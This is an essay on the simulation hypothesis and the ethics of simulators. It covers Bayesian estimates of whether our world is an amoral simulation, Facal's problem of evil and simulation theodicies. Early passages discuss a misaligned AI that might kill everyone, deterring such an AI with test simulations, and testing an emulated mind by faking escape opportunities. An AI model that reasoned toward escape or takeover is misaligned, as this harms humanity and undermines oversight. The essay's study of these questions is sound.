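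The AI being tested may have to be conscious, because if simulators never created conscious AI, a conscious AI in the real world would know it wasn't in a test. Matolcsi therefore says that even an AI that fails the test should end up satisfied that it existed. He would refuse to simulate an AI that could never be glad to exist, and admits that this leaves a gap in the plan. A real AI in constant misery could work out that no decent simulator had created it, and might then kill everyone. An indifferent civilisation running the same plan could close the gap by simulating miserable AIs too.

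It may be possible to avoid creating any of these people. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that if the AI reasons well about decisions, the rescuers only need to predict accurately what it would do and promise to reward it accordingly. Matolcsi wasn't sure anyone could predict a complicated mind without creating a conscious copy of it. He also wanted the plan to work on an AI that took simulations more seriously than promises. So the case for simulating conscious people depends on how a misaligned AI reasons and how accurately someone can predict its behaviour without simulating it.

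### Research that could prevent catastrophes

A well-meaning civilisation might also run simulations to learn how to protect itself. The Sentience Institute report suggests simulating many versions of the twenty-first century to see how often nuclear war breaks out or climate disasters lead to wars and pandemics. Researchers could try out a dangerous technology in a simulation before anyone built it. They could also compare how religious and secular values, or different moral theories, affect a society's chances over many generations.

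Such research might still be useful to a superintelligent AI. Saad points out that even this AI would have limited computing power and could not calculate a society's future exactly from fundamental physics. It would need approximations, and simulations are often a good way to get them. An AI whose only goal was to keep its makers safe might therefore simulate wars without being told to, and ignore the simulated casualties because they were not its makers.

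The same simulations could become catastrophes if the people inside are conscious, because each run would add suffering. Saad considers it more than 90 per cent likely that people will run at least thousands of large social simulations within a century, barring an early catastrophe or strict regulation. However, Saad expects more of them to lack conscious minds than to contain them. In some experiments, unconscious simulated subjects could replace animals or patients who would otherwise suffer.

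Well-meaning researchers may not notice the harm they cause. Saad describes a drug company that normally trained its AI model to avoid toxic molecules. To prepare for a conference, its researchers rewarded toxicity instead, and within six hours the model had found 40,000 molecules whose predicted toxicity exceeded a threshold based on one of the deadliest chemical weapons. The researchers had worked in the field for decades without thinking about this kind of misuse. People who run simulated pandemics to find better vaccines could similarly go years without asking whether their simulated patients were in pain.

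### Mistreating an AI in order to align it

Aligning an AI could itself require simulating conscious minds. Bradley and Saad imagine a company in 2080 that creates Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. There is strong evidence that she is conscious. The company tests her in virtual worlds, where it lets her think she has escaped and can copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change.

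Emma experiences about 10 million years of this, while less than two years pass for the company. Many copies of her are then tested in simulated groups for another 10 billion years. The copies don't know they are confined, and they seem to have chances to overthrow humanity. By the end, the company considers Emma aligned and safe to sell.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma, including destroying her copies, deceiving her, brainwashing her and making her work without pay. Some of these wrongs would be hard to avoid. For instance, to find out what an AI would do if it were free, the company has to convince it that it is free. Engineers could shape Emma to approve of how she is treated, but her approval would itself result from that treatment.

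The company could reply that a less scrupulous rival will get there first if it slows down. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, their fear of one another creates the race. They also argue that it would be unreasonable to think there is less than a 1 per cent chance that Emma has moral interests comparable to ours. Even at 1 per cent, 10 billion years of testing amounts to an expected 100 million years of experience that matters as much as ours.

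They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible or even unlikely. Among other measures, they suggest a pause in development, legal protection for AI systems that may have moral interests, and taxes on mistreating them. They also expect some advanced successors of today's AI to deserve moral consideration, though it is harder to know whether such unfamiliar minds are conscious or what would harm them.

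Emma's virtual worlds need not be ancestor simulations, but a company that wants to know how an AI will behave in the real world has reason to make its tests look like the present and fill them with realistic people. If those people were conscious and the company ignored their interests, its safety tests would be amoral simulations of lives like ours.

### What restraint needs besides alignment

Alignment is still important, because a civilisation that cares about simulated people can't rely on a misaligned AI to protect them. An aligned one could check every large computation for conscious minds and keep doing so for millions of years. For it to prevent amoral simulations, five further conditions have to hold:

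- The values it follows give weight to simulated people.
- It can tell which computations contain conscious minds, including its own.
- No operator can order it to ignore those minds or remove its concern for them.
- Everyone with enough computing power, now or later, either has such an AI or is unable to evade one.
- The civilisation gets this far without running amoral simulations to develop and test its AI.

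If each of the five conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold in about 33 per cent of the civilisations that aligned their AI. In the other 67 per cent, alignment alone would not prevent amoral simulations, though those civilisations might still run none if they found them useless or too dangerous.

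## What the suffering we observe says about possible simulators

Nobody has observed a posthuman civilisation, but if we live in a simulation, we can observe a world that one created. Our world contains smallpox, famine and childhood leukaemia. Simulators who thought it wrong to put people through such things would rarely create a world like this, while simulators who gave us no moral weight would have no such reason to avoid it. The suffering around us is therefore evidence against our being in a morally constrained simulation, but not against our being in an amoral one.

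### A worked example

We can use Bayes' rule to measure how strong this evidence is. The starting probabilities in the table don't account for how much suffering our world contains. To revise them, we multiply each one by the likelihood of a world like ours under that hypothesis, then rescale the results so they sum to 1.

| Possibility | Starting probability | Likelihood of a world like ours | Product | Revised probability |
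|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are unsimulated | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 80.6% |
| We are in a constrained simulation | 40% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.2% |
| We are in an amoral simulation | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 16.1% |

The chance that we are simulated falls from 50 per cent to about 19 per cent, but the chance that the simulation is amoral, if we are in one, rises from 20 per cent to about 83 per cent. Someone who does the calculation should therefore worry less about being in a simulation, but more about who would be running it.

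All these inputs are illustrative. The 0.05 is especially uncertain because it depends on what moral limits the simulators accept. The next table shows the results for other values of this input, with the rest unchanged.

| Likelihood of a world like ours in a constrained simulation | Chance that we are simulated | Amoral share of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 96% |
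| 0.05 | 19% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |

Even if no constrained simulator would create a world like ours, there is still a 17 per cent chance that we are in a simulation, all of it from amoral simulations. If the likelihood that a constrained simulator would create such a world is above 0.25, we are still more likely to be in a constrained simulation than an amoral one.

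The likelihoods of 1 are also debatable. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so a value of 1 does not mean that every unsimulated world is like ours. An amoral simulator that copied real history would produce about as much suffering as it contained, but another might prefer peaceful or bizarre worlds. If amoral simulations were only half as likely as unsimulated worlds to resemble ours, the chance that we are simulated would fall to 12 per cent, and the amoral share would be 71 per cent.

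We can also count the same evidence twice. Bostrom's formula counts simulated people whose experiences are broadly like ours. If we leave out simulations without plagues and wars because life in them is too different, we have already used the suffering as evidence and should not also multiply by 0.05.

### Facal's problem of evil for simulators

The traditional problem of evil is the question of why a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good would allow so much suffering. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, asks the same question about simulators. They would be nearly all-powerful within their simulation, because they wrote its software and could change it. They would also know nearly everything that happened there, because a simulation that nobody could inspect would be useless for research, entertainment or planning.

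Facal's example of pointless suffering is the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed around 12,000 people. If we are simulated, somebody could have known about the earthquake and prevented it, so our simulators must not have been good enough to prevent it. Facal thinks advanced civilisations would probably be better than that, and concludes that we are probably not simulated.

Facal expects simulators to be good because they would have to cooperate. Members of a cooperative species need some concern for one another, and they need to keep promises and punish cheats. Facal cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who describes such habits as programs built into our moral brains. The psychologist Michael Tomasello suggests that this concern might spread when a cooperative group grows and splits into smaller groups that still belong to one tribe, because people go on treating members of the other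 groups well. Facal expects the concern to extend eventually to beings who do not cooperate, including conscious simulated people, and cites humanity's widening moral concern as evidence that it can.

Tomasello's mechanism explains concern for people who may still be useful as partners or allies. Simulated people are neither, so Facal must assume that concern keeps spreading even when this reason for it no longer applies. His argument also applies only to simulators that evolved as a cooperative species. A misaligned AI that had replaced its makers could run simulations without having evolved that way.

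Facal considers several ways in which decent simulators might still have produced our world. One is that they set the starting conditions and then left the simulation to run. He replies that decent simulators would have built in automatic stops in case the suffering became unbearable, though he accepts that we may not have suffered enough to trigger them. If two world wars did not trigger these stops, they protect people from little.

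The simulators might also gain something that outweighs our suffering, such as knowing how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. Facal admits he has no definitive answer to this. He suggests that the simulators could have used inhabitants with no feelings, but such inhabitants would probably not behave realistically. His main reply is that we are more likely to be unsimulated than in a simulation with such a special purpose.

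He says the same about more exotic stories. In one, 1,000 years here take one second in the simulators' world, so they haven't had time to switch the simulation off. In another, our world is a downloadable game. He points out that each added detail makes the simulation hypothesis less probable.

This is true of each story separately, but we have to add their probabilities. Ten different stories with a 1 per cent chance each would have a combined chance of 10 per cent, the probability of amoral simulations in the worked example. Some details also imply many simulations. If anybody could download a world and run it at home, there could be billions of copies, and the people in them might greatly outnumber unsimulated people.

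### How rare amoral simulators would have to be

Facal says that he cannot put a number on how much suffering lowers the probability that we are simulated. The answer depends mainly on how probable amoral simulations were to begin with. Suppose we keep the 50 per cent chance of being unsimulated and the likelihood of 0.05, and divide the other 50 per cent differently:

| Starting probability of an amoral simulation | Starting probability of a constrained simulation | Revised chance that we are simulated |
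|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 6% |
| 10% | 40% | 19% |
| 25% | 25% | 34% |
| 40% | 10% | 45% |

If amoral simulations are very rare, the suffering we observe nearly rules out our being simulated, as Facal believes. If they are common, the suffering makes little difference to the probability that we are simulated.

Facal's argument that cruel simulators are rare is more convincing for malicious simulators than for indifferent ones. He calls simulators cruel if they do not care enough about our suffering to prevent it, and argues that malevolent beings could not have cooperated well enough to build a simulation. But people who are indifferent to their laboratory mice can still cooperate with each other.

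He also thinks it unlikely that a single "deviant" person created our world, because simulating a whole universe would take the resources of many people. On Bostrom's estimates, however, a lone simulator could manage with a computer the size of a large house.

The pseudonymous blogger Philosophy Bear expects illegal simulations to be much less common than legal ones. Amoral simulations could still be the more likely explanation of a world like ours. In the worked example, they start out a quarter as probable as constrained ones, but become five times as probable once we account for the suffering we observe.

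A small minority of simulators could also run most of the simulations. Marginal Revolution's *Does the simulation have an evil or indifferent designer?* (2008) compares ethical simulators to farmers who promise to grow apples only in environmentally friendly ways, which makes it harder to grow them cheaply. Evil simulators may be at a disadvantage too, because pursuing any special intention makes simulations harder to produce. The most productive simulators would then be indifferent to both kindness and cruelty.

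If 99 considerate civilisations run 1,000 simulations each and one indifferent civilisation runs a million, 91 per cent of the simulations are amoral even though 99 per cent of the civilisations are considerate. The comparison with apples assumes that simulators compete for resources or customers, and a civilisation with more computing power than it could use might not need to compete. But even without competition, somebody who thinks carefully about whether to create people will probably create fewer than somebody who doesn't.

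### Blaming simulators in order to excuse God

Some philosophers use the same facts to argue that we *are* simulated if a good God exists. Their argument concerns natural evil, which is suffering from causes that no human chose, such as earthquakes and diseases. Many theists think God allows murder because free will is valuable, but free will does not seem to explain earthquakes. If programmers chose our world's laws of nature, however, their free choices explain earthquakes too.

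Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that theists who claim to know that God exists are committed to thinking that our universe is most likely a computer simulation. He considers this very unpalatable and presents it as a problem for them.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part IV*, Johnson (2012) explains the reasoning with a story about a neighbour called Caleb. All the evidence suggests that Caleb has murdered a baby, but you somehow know for certain that he is incapable of anything so wicked. You would conclude that somebody else did it, not that murdering a baby is acceptable. Similarly, theists who are certain that God is good should conclude that somebody else designed our world, with its tsunamis. God could still have designed the universe that contains the programmers and their computer.

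Dainton is more sympathetic to theism and defends this as a serious solution. He compares the suffering in our world to the violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* video games, for which the designers are responsible. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups such explanations with older ones that blame natural evils on fallen angels or on the sins of the first humans. Facal reports that Dustin Crummett, who defended the simulation version in 2021, calls them all "subsumption theodicies" because they treat natural evils as a kind of moral evil. Blaming the first humans doesn't explain why animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before any human existed, a problem the simulation version avoids.

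Dainton says that natural evil "turbocharges" the simulation argument for convinced theists, making them almost certain that they are simulated even if they would otherwise expect few simulations. In the worked example, suppose a theist thinks that God would almost never allow a world like ours to exist unsimulated, and so lowers the first likelihood from 1 to 0.001. The chance of being simulated then rises from 50 per cent to 99.6 per cent. If the theist starts with only a 5 per cent chance, divided between constrained and amoral simulations in the same proportions as before, it rises to about 93 per cent.

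Facal objects that we are much surer that suffering exists than that we are simulated, so we should use the suffering to judge the simulation hypothesis. But Dainton's theist does this too. Facal and the theist disagree about how likely an unsimulated world is to contain suffering like ours. Someone with no religious beliefs would expect geology and natural selection to cause a good deal of it, and so has no reason to lower that likelihood.

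The amoral share is about 83 per cent either way, because the likelihood of an unsimulated world does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of simulation. Schwitzgebel reaches a similar view of our possible simulators without using numbers. He says that if we are simulated, everything bad about the world would seem to reflect deliberate cruelty or callous disregard.

A theist also has to explain why God would let anyone run such a simulation. One of Johnson's readers makes an objection like Bayle's, that a God who let programmers create our world gave them too much freedom. Dainton replies that the laws of nature already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering. This reply is weaker if we are simulated, because those laws would then be the simulators' work and would be little evidence of what God permits.

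Some theists say instead that God has reasons for natural evil that we cannot understand, and we could say the same about benevolent simulators. In part III of the same series, Johnson (2012) answers that even if such reasons are possible, evil still makes God's existence less probable. Similarly, hidden reasons might raise the likelihood of a world like ours in a constrained simulation from 0.05 to 0.2. They could raise it to 1 only if benevolent simulators were as likely as indifferent ones to create a world like ours.

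### Suffering that nobody felt

Our world may contain less suffering than it seems to. Facal discusses Bostrom's suggestion that simulators might have given us false memories of pain that nobody felt. Bostrom concedes that this can't explain away pain someone is feeling now. Facal adds that remembering past pain can bring painful feelings back, so at least that suffering is real. He also finds it hard to see why simulators would plant such memories. But they might want to study people who behave as if they had lived through a war, and giving people false memories would be kinder than putting them through a real one.

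A simulation might also have begun recently. If ours began in 1900, the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 never happened and nobody died in it. Other people's pain may be unreal too, if they are background characters without consciousness. Each of us can be sure only of our own present experience, so a woman with a kidney stone has better evidence than her doctor does that she is not in a painless simulation.

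If 10 per cent of constrained simulations looked as harsh as ours but contained little real suffering, the likelihood would rise from 0.05 to about 0.15. The chance that we are simulated would then be 24 per cent, and the amoral share would fall from 83 to about 63 per cent. This result assumes that benevolent simulators would put some effort into making their worlds look terrible.

We cannot take such doubts very far without undermining the simulation argument itself. Philosophy Bear points out that if we cannot trust our memories or reasoning, we cannot trust what led us to consider simulations. Simulators could also have hidden suffering from us, so there may be more of it than we think.

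### Compensation after death

Simulators might allow real suffering and make up for it later. Bostrom says that if we are simulated, an afterlife in another simulation or in the simulators' own world would be a real possibility. We would not expect to see any sign of it while we were alive.

People disagree about whether later happiness can justify earlier suffering, but the likelihood of a world like ours in a constrained simulation depends on what simulators believe. If many moral simulators think an afterlife makes suffering acceptable, such a world is less surprising.

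However, an afterlife makes suffering easier to excuse without giving simulators a reason to include it. Philosophy Bear suggests a possible reason, which the post calls diversity utilitarianism, the view that a happy life adds less value if it closely resembles lives that already exist. Simulators who held this view would first create every kind of blissful life they could. They might then simulate harder lives like ours, because these produce people with different personalities, and later move those people to a pleasant afterlife.

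The simulators would probably never run out of different happy lives to simulate. Philosophy Bear cites Chalmers's claim that a kilogram of matter could simulate 100 years of life for 10 billion people. Our galaxy has a mass of about 1.5 trillion suns, or 3 × 10^42 kilograms, enough for about 3 × 10^52 lives. But if happy lives could differ in just 300 independent yes-or-no ways, there would be about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations. The simulators would exhaust these only if they considered most of them too similar to count, and Philosophy Bear acknowledges that we have no way to measure how much difference is enough.

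Compensation also uses computing power. If each person lived for 50 years and then had a 500-year afterlife, simulating them would take 11 times as much computation as simulating their life alone. An indifferent simulator with the same computer could run 11 histories for every one that a compensating simulator ran, so simulations with an afterlife would tend to be outnumbered.

### Lives that are good on balance

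Perhaps simulators owe us only lives with more good in them than bad. Philosophy Bear imagines us complaining to a simulator, who asks whether we would prefer never to have existed. When we answer that she could have made things much better, she explains that she has limited computing power, and has it only for her research. If she used it to create blissful lives, she would lose her funding. She asks how she has wronged us, since we get lives worth living and she gets her data.

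This defence works much better for a junior researcher than for a whole civilisation, which could change the rules about funding. It also doesn't explain suffering that the research doesn't need. Dainton cites an estimate of about 80,000 deaths a year from childhood cancers, and notes that elephants, which rarely get cancer, have twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have only one. A simulator who gave humans the extra copies could save many of those children. She might refuse because she needed to reproduce human biology exactly, but research on the causes of wars, for example, probably wouldn't require that.

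The defence also depends on whose life has to be good on balance. Our world may well pass if humanity as a whole only has to experience more good than bad, but it seems to fail if every person's life has to be worth living, because some children live only a short time and spend most of it in pain. Philosophy Bear's simulator could meet the stricter standard by giving those children an afterlife or by simulating the most miserable lives in too little detail for anyone to feel them, but the defence would then also depend on compensation or unfelt suffering.

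Moral simulators may differ in how much suffering they allow. Suppose that half of the 40 per cent assigned to constrained simulations goes to strict simulators and half to lenient ones, and that the likelihood of a world like ours is 0.01 under strict simulators and 0.5 under lenient ones. The chance that we are simulated is then about 29 per cent. If we are, our simulators are about equally likely to be amoral or lenient, and the chance that they are strict is about 1 per cent.
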